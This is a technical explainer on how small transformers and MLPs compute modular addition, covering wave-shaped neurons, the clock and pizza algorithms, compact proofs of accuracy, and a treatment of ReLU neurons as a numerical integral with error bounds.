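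As α increased, the networks' values changed from pizza-like to clock-like, with the transition at a higher α in wider networks. Some networks had intermediate values, perhaps because they ran a different algorithm on each circle. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues also found a network of width 1,024 with fully learned attention and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, well inside the pizza range. Training therefore does not always find the clock algorithm that learned attention makes possible.

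### A shared first-layer neuron

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks have the same kind of neuron in their first MLP layer. This "simple neuron" has the weights that Gromov wrote down. Its pre-activation is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), and its write weight for answer c is proportional to cos(wc + φ + ψ), where w = 2πf/n for a modulus n and a frequency f.

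McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with constant or learned attention, as well as networks made only of MLP layers, with one to four layers each. For many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, they trained ten networks from different random starts and replaced the neurons with fitted waves. A combination passed only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy, and a large share of the combinations passed. In the MLP-only networks, separate waves in a and b were enough for every layer. In transformers, they were enough only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b.

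Nanda and colleagues' formulas for neurons in a one-layer transformer include products of an a-wave and a b-wave, while McCracken and colleagues use a sum of the two waves. The formulas differ partly because Nanda and colleagues fitted the activations after ReLU, and McCracken and colleagues fitted the pre-activations. Applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates product terms, so both fits can be right. The two groups still disagree about whether attention has already made products before the MLP layer.

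Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed circles when plotted. The rest formed lines and looping curves. McCracken and colleagues found that the lines and curves appear when the two plotted directions belong to different frequencies, and that plotting two directions of the same frequency gives circles.

### Remainders, exact and approximate

The same work proposes one algorithm for all of these networks, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. If the first two are 3 and 10, the remainder modulo 91 is 10.

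With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so its value depends only on the remainder modulo 6. With the prime modulus 67, no wave repeats exactly within the 67 numbers, but at frequency 11 six steps cover 66/67 of a turn, so the wave has nearly the same value at 0, 6, 12 and 18. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and adding the scores from all the frequencies picks out the number that these approximate cosets share.

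They claim that a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough. The reason is that at a random frequency, a wrong answer's score averages about zero. The chance that its total over m frequencies stays close to the right answer's score of m falls exponentially as m grows. There are n − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so m has to grow only logarithmically. Their theorem says that the right answer wins by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

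m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For a margin of about 0.16m and even odds, this simplifies to m > ln n. With n = 113, ln n is 4.7, so five frequencies should be enough, which is the number Nanda and colleagues found. The derivation replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which overstates the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones, so the constants are only estimates. The logarithmic growth does not depend on this approximation, and it fits trained networks with moduli up to several thousand. The exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which uses every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

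The remainder account probably adds little to saying that the neurons are waves, since McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any sine-wave neuron satisfies their definition of an approximate coset. Better evidence for the account comes from networks trained with modulus 66, which favoured frequencies that give exact remainders. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports a multidimensional version of the account for networks that add several numbers modulo p side by side. Neither version explains how ReLUs convert pre-activations into the scores. The 2025 work also leaves open how many neurons each frequency needs, so as an account of the MLP layer it stays at level 2.

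### A pizza inside the clock network

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. If a neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, its pre-activation is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

This depends only on the two coordinates of the midpoint, so all such neurons with the same frequency together trace out the pizza's disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons keep the circles for a and b separate. That takes four coordinates and gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

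Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as their main examples. In each network, two directions explained over 99% of the variance in the pre-activations of all the neurons at one frequency. The MLP layer of the supposed clock network therefore also computed from midpoints. They then trained 703 networks of each of four types. Networks with constant and learned attention had very similar distributions of phases, and the phases for a and b were usually close together. Only networks that received the two embeddings concatenated, instead of added, formed the torus.

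The evidence that constant and learned attention are equivalent is mixed. On gradient symmetricity, the statistical distance between networks with the two types was 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most dissimilar types. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label the 0.78 a very strong difference in their table. They also found that a few first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention already contain waves in a + b, and concluded that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that two attention heads compute products.

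The disc also describes only what enters the MLP layer, whereas Zhong and colleagues had relied partly on the logits, which barely depended on a − b in their clock network. Such logits do not rule out a pizza network, because Yip and colleagues showed that secondary frequencies can hide a dependence on a − b. Most likely, the MLP layers in both kinds of network mainly turn sums of waves into products, and learned attention does a varying share of this conversion.

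### The same waves in other tasks

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that earlier analyses of multiplication modulo a prime had found every frequency in the embeddings because they listed the numbers in the wrong order. This had made multiplication look like a harder case. Modulo 5, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so every nonzero number is a power of 2, and its exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying 4 by 3 means adding their logarithms, 2 and 3, to get 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2¹ = 2. Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 5 is therefore addition modulo 4 with the numbers relabelled.

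Nguyen trained the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113, where every nonzero number is a power of 3. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding's Fourier spectrum was flat and none of the 512 neurons had a dominant frequency. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by their base-3 logarithm, four key frequencies stood out (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 neurons had more than 85% of their Fourier energy at one frequency. The pattern appeared for ten primes, and in about 80% of random initializations for 113. Three of the four frequencies share a factor with 112, the modulus for the logarithms, so they give exact remainders. This is only weak support for the remainder account, because 32 of the 56 available frequencies share a factor with 112.

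Nguyen reuses the explanation of the MLP layer from the work on addition. The spectra show that the neurons are tuned to waves in the logarithms, which is again level 2. The spectra would have looked like noise to anyone who did not know which order to use.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, made addition part of a longer task. Their two-layer transformer reads a few assignments such as b = 17 and then must compute b + 19 modulo 59. Its only MLP layer comes after the second attention layer. Attention first marks each number with the name of its variable and then fetches the numbers to be added. The MLP layer receives nearly the same vector whether the problem contains variables or plain numbers.

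Exoo and colleagues tested the MLP layer in isolation by feeding it the sum of what attention copies from two numbers. It gave the right answer for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%). They also compared the pre-activations of neuron 70 with Gromov's formula at frequency 11 and found a near-perfect match.

This analysis covers one training run and shows the match for one of 512 neurons. The isolated circuit also includes the trained MLP layer, so its accuracy does not show how the neurons compute the answer. The waves recur in many networks, but that does not explain how the ReLUs turn them into an answer.

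## Proofs of accuracy, and why the MLP is their bottleneck

If we fully understood how a network computes its answers, we could work out how often it is right without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test of explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to write a checking program, which takes a network's weights and returns a number. They prove that, for any network with the same architecture, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on the trained weights therefore gives a proven lower bound on the trained network's accuracy.

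Because the argument covers every possible set of weights, a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. For example, if the program relies on the idea that a network attends to large numbers, but the network attends to small ones, the bound will still be correct but close to zero.

A program that always returns zero is also valid, and it needs no computation. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, but takes the most computation. A useful explanation should do better than a compromise between these extremes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the two goals as tightness, meaning a bound close to the true accuracy, and compactness, meaning a proof that takes little computation to check. Gross and colleagues measure compactness by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs, because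 the general argument is short by comparison. Researchers can use this method only to grade explanations and still have to find them another way.

A proof of accuracy is also a stricter test than the ablations in earlier sections, because it must assume that anything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head, a residual stream of 32 dimensions and no MLP layer. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starts, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

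The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by e^1.24, or about 3.5. Given 10, 9, 5 and 3, the head therefore puts about 77% of its attention on the 10 and 22% on the 9.

There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so checking all of them is feasible. The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 20, 7, 12, 3, and the network answers from the last position. If the network is right on 20, 7, 7, 3 and on 20, 12, 12, 3, whatever the order of the first three numbers, then it is also right on 20, 7, 12, 3. The actual proof also has to allow for some extra effects of position. The checker therefore needs only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because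 the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

To take less than cubic time, the checker can't examine every combination of three numbers. It can treat all small enough numbers together and assume the worst case for them, since they get little attention. It can also bound different parts of the network separately, but this loses information about how their contributions combine. For example, suppose two parts contribute 5 and −4 to a score for one token, and −4 and 5 for another. The total is always 1, but adding the separate minimums gives −8. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of the shared token from one part to the other before taking minimums, which recovers the correct total of 1 in this example.

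They built 102 strategies in all. The table shows several of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without moving averages between parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, with attention scores reduced to their main pattern plus an error term | 4 million | 67.5% |
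| The same, with the error bounded without multiplying any of its matrices together | 2 million | 31.6% |

The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy within five percentage points of the one found by running every input, and it takes about four million times less computation. It also works for longer lists. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

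The results for the subcubic strategies are less impressive. The last two rows use more detailed knowledge of the attention scores, but they save no computation at this size, partly because the checker still has to multiply out the matrices that do the copying. Gross and colleagues found no way to handle those matrices with less computation. They also acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

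To test the link between proof length and understanding, the researchers counted how many free numbers each strategy leaves unexplained. The count is about a billion for running every input, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the subcubic ones. Shorter proofs leave less unexplained, but most of this trend comes from the gap between the first strategy and the rest. Applying one strategy to different networks gives better evidence. The more completely a single pattern described a network's attention scores, the tighter its bound was, even though the proofs took the same amount of computation. For the strategy with the clearest trend, how well the pattern fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

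### Errors without structure

The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, which is the product of four weight matrices. Nearly all of this table follows one pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the number being attended to. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, and the remainder looked like noise.

The noise does little harm. Attention depends on differences between scores, so the noise matters only through how much two entries in the same row can differ. In the network they examined most closely, the largest such difference was 1.85, while the scores of two neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, both measured before the network rescales its scores. But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, and the bounds that take less computation are much looser.

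| How the checker bounds the noise | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply out only some of them | 5.7 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Work through the matrices one at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

The third row shows where the slack comes from. The four noise matrices can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. A vector would be stretched that much only if it pointed in the worst direction for each matrix in turn. The worst directions don't line up, so the actual product stretches a vector by a factor of at most 7.6. The checker can't use this smaller bound without either multiplying the matrices or having a reason why the directions don't line up.

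A sum of small errors has the same problem. If 32 terms are each either 0.1 or −0.1, their total could be as large as 3.2, but if the signs are random, its size will typically be about 0.1 × √32, or 0.57.

With a possible error of 97, the proof can't guarantee which of two numbers gets more attention unless they differ by roughly 14. When Gross and colleagues switched to this bound, the guaranteed accuracy of the network fell from 63.5% to 29.3%, though the network hadn't changed. They call this problem compounding structureless errors and expect it to be common in larger networks. Slides from a talk by the same team, *Compact Proofs* (2024), also list computation that grows exponentially with the number of layers as an open problem.

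### What a ReLU layer adds to the cost

All of this work was on networks without MLP layers, where the matrices along each path multiply together into one table that the checker can inspect. A ReLU between two matrices prevents them from being multiplied together in this way.

We could restore the collapse by finding out which neurons are on, as in the two-neuron example at the start, but the number of on-off patterns grows quickly. Ten neurons that take the same two inputs can have at most 56 patterns, because ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 regions. A second layer of ten neurons can cut each region into at most 56 smaller ones, which raises the limit to 3,136 patterns, and a third layer raises it to 175,616.

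Yip and colleagues describe nonlinear layers as the main obstacle to shorter explanations of small transformers, in the sense that their share of the cost grows fastest. Their own example is addition modulo 59 with an MLP layer of 512 neurons. If we take the residual stream to have 128 dimensions, as in Nanda and colleagues' network, then each of the layer's two matrices has 512 × 128 = 65,536 weights. There are 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so running all of them takes

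3,481 × 65,536 ≈ 228 million multiplications per matrix.

These networks have constant attention, so each pre-activation is the sum of a contribution from a and a contribution from b. For the input matrix, we can therefore compute the contributions of the 59 numbers once, with 59 × 65,536 (about 3.9 million) multiplications, and then add them in pairs. This doesn't work for the output matrix, because activations after a ReLU can't be split into a contribution from a and one from b, so the second half of the layer takes more computation.

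Yip and colleagues aim for a method whose cost is linear in the number of parameters, with one step per weight and one per input:

65,536 + 3,481 ≈ 69,000 steps.

This is about 3,300 times less computation than running every input through one matrix. They consider it the least computation possible, and a checker that skipped some of the weights could hardly guarantee anything about them. The advantage grows with the size of the task. For addition modulo 113, running every input through one matrix takes 837 million multiplications, while the check takes about 78,000 steps.

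By this standard, the accounts of the MLP layer by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues save no work, since both relied on running the layer on every input. Researchers have since used compact proofs on networks with ReLU layers in two cases. For modular addition they used an integral, and for permutations they used a fuller account of the weights.

### Language models in 2026

Both of those proofs required people to work out the algorithm by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how one might build a proof automatically from a crosscoder. This is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations at many layers from one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof follows the reconstruction through the model and bounds its error at each layer:

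error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. If K were 3 at each of four layers, an error in the first layer's input could grow 81-fold.

For MLP layers, the new error comes partly from several features contributing to the same neuron. For each neuron and token, the method keeps only the feature that contributes most to the pre-activation. Suppose three features contribute 3, −1 and 0.5. The neuron's true activation is ReLU(2.5) = 2.5, but the largest feature alone gives 3. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the error can't exceed the sum of the ignored contributions' absolute values, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Multiplying this by the length of the neuron's write vector bounds the resulting error in the layer's output. If one feature usually dominated, the checker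 wouldn't need to consider every combination of features.

This is not a good approximation in ordinary crosscoders. On TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories, the largest feature made up only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Training crosscoders with a penalty on all contributions except the largest raised this share to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

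They tested the result in the model's second layer by deleting every feature except the largest one at each neuron. They scored each reconstruction by how much it repaired the damage from deleting the whole layer. With an ordinary crosscoder, the largest features alone repaired only 10% as much damage as the full reconstruction. With a moderate penalty, they repaired 63% as much, which is a large improvement. But these percentages are relative to the crosscoder's full reconstruction, which was itself poor in later layers and repaired only 13% of the damage in the last one. The largest feature at each neuron also changes from token to token, so the neurons haven't acquired single meanings.

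The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for individual MLP layers but still vacuous for the whole model, so the current proof guarantees nothing about how well the model predicts text.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) obtained exact guarantees by narrowing the claim and changing the model. The task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The model is the size of GPT-2, but Somani removed its layer normalisation and replaced selected attention heads with short symbolic programs. The model also uses LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. In the final circuit, the first MLP layer reads the token embeddings, and one program head passes the result to the logits.

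A solver (software that proves a logical statement or finds a counterexample) confirmed that the circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. It also confirmed that small changes to the final residual stream can't alter the choice, and that deleting any one of the circuit's three connections makes the circuit fail on half of the prompts.

For a given prompt, exact arithmetic establishes whether each pre-activation in the MLP layer is positive or negative. With these signs fixed, the layer is linear for that prompt, and the whole circuit reduces to a few numbers. But this has to be repeated for each of the 1,280 prompts, so it compresses nothing and doesn't explain how the neurons detect the quotation mark. By the standard of compact proofs, this method is close to running the model on every input.

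The guarantee also doesn't apply to the original model. Deleting both of the heads that the programs replace still left the original model with 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, so it had another way to reach the answer. Somani states this limit and also reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

Another approach is to check the substitutes that researchers use when they can't interpret an MLP layer directly. One such substitute, the transcoder, is a wider layer trained to imitate the MLP layer's output with few units active at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how far the two can differ. For each layer of GPT-2, they took a region containing the activations for a sentence and for versions of it with synonyms swapped in. They used verification software to find an upper limit on the largest difference in that region,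 and searched for points with large differences to find a lower limit.

Both limits were larger in later layers. The upper limit could have risen only because the software's bounds became looser, but the rise in the lower limit means that the transcoders get worse. Ladner and Althoff could not carry useful bounds through the whole model because the regions became too large, so they built a new region from sampled activations at each layer. Their results limit how far one can trust an interpretation based on current transcoders, but they don't show that the original MLP layers have no short explanation.

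### Worst cases and averages

Compact proofs may be too strict a test of an explanation. A bound can become much weaker because small errors could add up, even if they never do. In the attention example, the guaranteed accuracy fell by more than half, although the explanation of the main pattern was the same and just as accurate.

Gross and colleagues partly concede this. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why noise fails to build up across layers. But they also argue that difficulties in proving things about a network are difficulties in understanding it. These positions are hard to combine. If some noise has no short explanation, a loose bound might mean either that we have missed part of the algorithm or that there was nothing more to find.

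They suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case. They point to work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to. For the 32 errors of size 0.1, such an argument would give a typical total of 0.57 instead of a maximum of 3.2. Mechanistic estimates apply this idea to a network's average behaviour. The result is no longer a guarantee, since an unnoticed connection between the errors could make it wrong.

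How much this matters depends on the purpose. The accuracy in a compact proof is an average over inputs, and the pessimism applies only to the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Treating these parts as ordinary noise seems reasonable for estimating accuracy, but it is riskier when someone may be looking for inputs that make the network fail. Yip and colleagues warn that an unexplained MLP layer leaves many free parameters in which unusual behaviour could go undetected, and an estimate that treats those parameters as noise would not reveal it either.

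## A proof for one MLP: its neurons as a numerical integral

Yip and colleagues worked out how the ReLUs in one modular-addition network produce their output, then used the explanation to bound the error. The network, which also appears in the estimates above, has constant attention with four heads, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 512 ReLU neurons. It was trained on addition modulo 59, and after 10,000 passes through 80% of the pairs, it answered all 3,481 correctly.

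Zhong and colleagues had shown that the MLP layer in networks of this kind doubles the angle of a midpoint, as the pizza algorithm requires, but not how its ReLUs do so.

### Patterns in the weights

Yip and colleagues took each neuron's write weights for the 59 answers from the neuron-logit map. (The route around the MLP layer accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the logits of most such networks.) They then described each neuron's input and write weights as waves.

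For most neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the pre-activations and over 98% of the variance in the write weights. The frequency is nearly always the same for both. The network's key frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22, and the neurons of each frequency have phases all around the circle. At frequency 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians (about 3°) apart on average, which implies a group of about 116 neurons.

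The most useful pattern is that a neuron whose input wave has phase φ has write weights with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. In Gromov's formula, the output phase is the sum of the phases for a and b, and constant attention makes those two phases equal here. The forum post *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* studied an MLP with separate input weights for a and b, and found waves of the same frequency and size for both inputs, but usually with different phases.

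We can check the doubling by hand on real weights. An earlier workshop version of the work is Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024), *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*. The poster by Yip, Agrawal and Gross prints the weights of the 44 neurons that, as Zhong and colleagues had found, turn a midpoint at angle t into roughly 8 cos(2t + 2). Suppose a neuron's read vector has length r and angle θ, and its read and write waves are equally strong. The doubling rule then predicts a write weight of r cos(2θ + 2), where the 2 is in radians (about 115°). For the first five neurons on the list, this gives:

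| Read vector | Angle θ | Predicted write weight | Actual write weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.530, −1.135) | −65° | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| (−0.164, −1.100) | −98° | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| (1.210, −0.370) | −17° | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| (−0.478, −1.072) | −114° | −0.47 | −0.46 |
| (−1.017, 0.799) | 142° | 1.02 | 1.10 |

The weights look irregular mainly because the list is not in order of angle.

### From a sum to an integral

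Take the neurons of one key frequency k, and let w = 2πk/59. Up to a constant, the pre-activation of neuron i is the average of two waves with the same phase φᵢ, which we can rewrite as a product:

½ [cos(wa + φᵢ) + cos(wb + φᵢ)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(s + φᵢ), where s = w(a + b)/2.

The first factor is the same for every neuron in the group. ReLU(5x) equals 5 ReLU(x), and the same holds for any positive factor, so we can move this one outside the ReLU. If it is negative, we move its absolute value outside and absorb the minus sign by shifting φᵢ by half a turn. That shifts the doubled phase by a full turn, so the write weights stay the same. The group's contribution to the logit of answer c is then

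|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · Σᵢ Wᵢ ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) cos(wc + 2φᵢ),

where Wᵢ combines the strengths of the neuron's input and output waves.

Yip and colleagues treat this sum as an approximation to what an infinitely wide layer would compute, with a neuron at every phase t. The sum becomes the integral of ReLU(cos(s + t)) cos(wc + 2t) over the whole circle, which takes three steps to work out:

1. Let u = s + t. As t goes once around the circle, so does u, and the second factor becomes cos(wc − 2s + 2u).
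2. Expand this factor into cos(wc − 2s) cos 2u − sin(wc − 2s) sin 2u. ReLU(cos u) has the same value at u and −u, while sin 2u has opposite values, so the sine term cancels over the circle.
3. ReLU(cos u) equals cos u between −90° and 90° and is zero elsewhere. Over that range, the integral of cos u cos 2u is the integral of ½ cos u + ½ cos 3u, which is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

The result is

∫ ReLU(cos(s + t)) cos(wc + 2t) dt = (2/3) cos(wc − 2s) = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

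Multiplied by the factor outside the sum, this is exactly the logit of the pizza algorithm.

The calculation also shows what happens to the extra waves that a ReLU creates. The activation of a single neuron contains many of them:

ReLU(cos u) = 1/π + ½ cos u + (2/3π) cos 2u − (2/15π) cos 4u + …

The network needs only the cos 2u term. As t goes around the circle, the write weights go through two full waves, and the product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero. All the other terms therefore cancel across the group, although no single neuron removes them.

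### Neurons as rectangles

A numerical integral approximates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Here, each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its height is the neuron's activation times its write weight, and its width is Wᵢ, scaled so that the widths in a group add up to 2π.

The simplest case is a = b = c = 0, where s is 0 and the curve is ReLU(cos t) cos 2t. With 16 evenly spaced neurons, the heights are:

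| Phase | Activation | Write weight | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22.5° and −22.5° | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.653 each |
| 45° and −45° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 67.5° and −67.5° | 0.383 | −0.707 | −0.271 each |
| 90° and beyond | 0 | various | 0 |

The heights add up to 1.765. Each rectangle has a width of 2π/16 = 0.393, so the total area is 0.693, compared with 0.667 for the integral. With eight neurons, only the one at 0° contributes, and the area is 2π/8 = 0.785. With 32, the area is 0.673. As the number of neurons doubles from 8 to 16 to 32, the error falls from 18% to 4% to 1%, or by about a factor of four each time.

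For an answer a quarter-turn from the correct one, the write weights are −sin 2t. The contributions from the neurons at 22.5° and −22.5° then cancel, as do those from every other such pair, so the score is 0, as it should be.

In the workshop version, Yip and colleagues contrast this with the idea that neurons are switches that test for a feature. About half of the neurons in a group are on for any given input, but knowing which ones are on reveals little about the answer until their outputs are added up.

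Wang and colleagues did a similar calculation for a layer in which a and b have separate random phases. A neuron then contributes (4/3π²) cos(w(a + b − c)) on average. The factor that depends on a − b disappears, because averaging over the difference between the phases smooths it out. They proved that, for any given pair of inputs, N such neurons give the right answer with probability at least

1 − 2p exp(−NΔ²/72), where Δ = (4/3π²)(1 − cos(2π/p)).

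For p = 59, this is above zero only with more than about 590 million neurons, so the proof does not explain why 512 are enough.

### Bounding the error

The next question is how far a trained layer can be from the integral. Yip and colleagues begin by splitting each ReLU in two:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

The x/2 half adds nothing to the integral, because cos(s + t) and cos(wc + 2t) have different frequencies, so the |x|/2 half supplies the whole 2/3. The x/2 half is also linear, so its effect on the logits is a contribution from a plus a contribution from b, which one can look up in a 59-by-59 table.

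An experiment on a similar network supports this split. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a layer of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x² but fell to 4.1% with x, about what guessing would give.

To bound the error of the |x| half, Yip and colleagues use the slope of the curve

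h(t) = |cos(s + t)| cos(wc + 2t).

This slope is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the height of the neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Integrating this bound over a rectangle of width D centred on the phase gives an error of at most D²/2. The formula for off-centre rectangles is slightly longer but just as quick to compute.

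They improve the bound by moving all the neurons onto one half of the circle, where the gaps between them are smaller. This works because h repeats every half-turn, so moving a neuron by half a turn doesn't change the value of h. They also add a term for phases that are not exactly doubled. At frequency 12, moving the neurons lowers the total bound from 86% to 70% of the integral's average size.

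| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average absolute value of the integral. Guessing that the integral is zero, which requires no knowledge of the layer, would give an error of 100%, so the bounds are non-vacuous. Computing them takes about one step per neuron plus one per possible number, because the slope limit covers all inputs at once. The actual errors come from checking every sum a + b by brute force.

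This count excludes the work of extracting the phases and widths from the weight matrices. Yip and colleagues do not give a complete description that can be checked quickly enough, and they leave that to future work.

The bounds are also too loose to guarantee correct answers. If a = b and the four frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 4 and an answer 3 places away scores 1.74, a difference of 2.26. The proved bounds allow errors that could change this difference by up to 2.8, while the actual errors could change it by only about 0.2. The bounds also leave out the x/2 half, the biases and the route around the MLP layer. The result partly reaches level 4 because it bounds the main part of the layer's computation, but unlike the proofs for the largest of four numbers, it does not prove the network's accuracy.

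### Results for 151 networks

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks, including the original one, trained from different random starts. In 100 of them, each neuron's main frequency was the same on both sides, excluding neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 networks had fewer than ten mismatched neurons, and the remaining 24 had ten or more.

The other patterns were less consistent, even among the 100 best networks. Phase doubling held closely at every key frequency in 78 of them. Only 54 passed the test for evenly spread phases, which required the average gap between phases to be larger than the standard deviation of the gaps. This test is lenient, because the two are about equal when phases are independent and random. McCracken and colleagues also found evenly spread phases in only about half of the neuron groups they looked at.

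The sums were more regular than the phases. Across the 100 networks, 295 of the 358 key frequencies (82%) had actual integration errors that were all below 0.1, compared with an uninformed baseline of 0.85. The median error bound for these frequencies was 0.40. Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration occurs in most trained networks. That seems reasonable, but they computed these errors only for the two thirds of networks that passed the frequency test.

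### Secondary frequencies

If the integral fully accounted for the logits, they would follow the pizza formula. Yip and colleagues compared the logits with both the pizza formula and the clock formula, which does not depend on a − b. The table gives the share of the variance each formula explains.

| | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| All of the logits | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Only the part from the \|x\|/2 half of each ReLU | 0.99 | 0.85 |

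The |x|/2 half runs the pizza algorithm almost perfectly, but something in the other half makes the total look like the clock algorithm.

The cause is a second, weaker wave in the neurons' inputs. In the main network, it almost always has twice the neuron's main frequency. Neurons of frequency 12 have a weaker wave at 24, and neurons of frequency 22 have one at 15, because 44 and 59 − 44 = 15 give the same cosine. Its phase is about 2φ plus half a turn. With this wave included, the pre-activation is proportional to

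cos(w(a − b)/2) cos u − β cos(w(a − b)) cos 2u,

where u = s + φ as before and β is the relative strength of the second wave. The minus sign comes from the extra half-turn. Since the x/2 half of the ReLU is linear, it passes the second wave on unchanged. The second wave already has the same frequency as the write weights, so it survives the integral and adds

−(πβ/2) cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

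to the logit of c. For the pizza algorithm's weak inputs, w(a − b) is close to 180° and its cosine is close to −1, so the added term raises the score of the correct answer. When a and b are equal, the term lowers the correct score, but the pizza algorithm has plenty to spare there.

For example, if the added term is a quarter as strong as the main one, the size of the total changes as follows:

| Angle between a and b | Main wave alone | With the second wave |
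|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.75 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.25 |

The scores now depend much less on a − b, which is why the clock formula fits them so well. (The table ignores the second wave's smaller effect on the |x|/2 half.) The correction is common in the other networks too. Across the random starts, about 84% of neurons had their second-largest wave at twice the main frequency.

The peak stays at the correct answer when the second wave is included. Step 2 of the derivation requires only that the activation have the same value at u and −u, and adding a multiple of cos 2u preserves this. For any such activation, the logit is cos(w(a + b − c)) multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b, so the correct answer scores highest as long as that factor is positive. The argument would also cover square input waves like those that Swaroop found, if a and b had the same phase.

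### Why the bound is so loose

The proved bounds are roughly 10 to 20 times the actual errors. Part of this gap is unavoidable with a bound based only on slope. If the 116 neurons at frequency 12 were evenly spaced around the circle, adding up D²/2 for each would give a bound of about 20%, though the true error would be only about 0.1%. The curve lies above the rectangle on one side of each phase and below it on the other, so most of the error cancels, but the slope bound adds the errors as if they all had the same sign.

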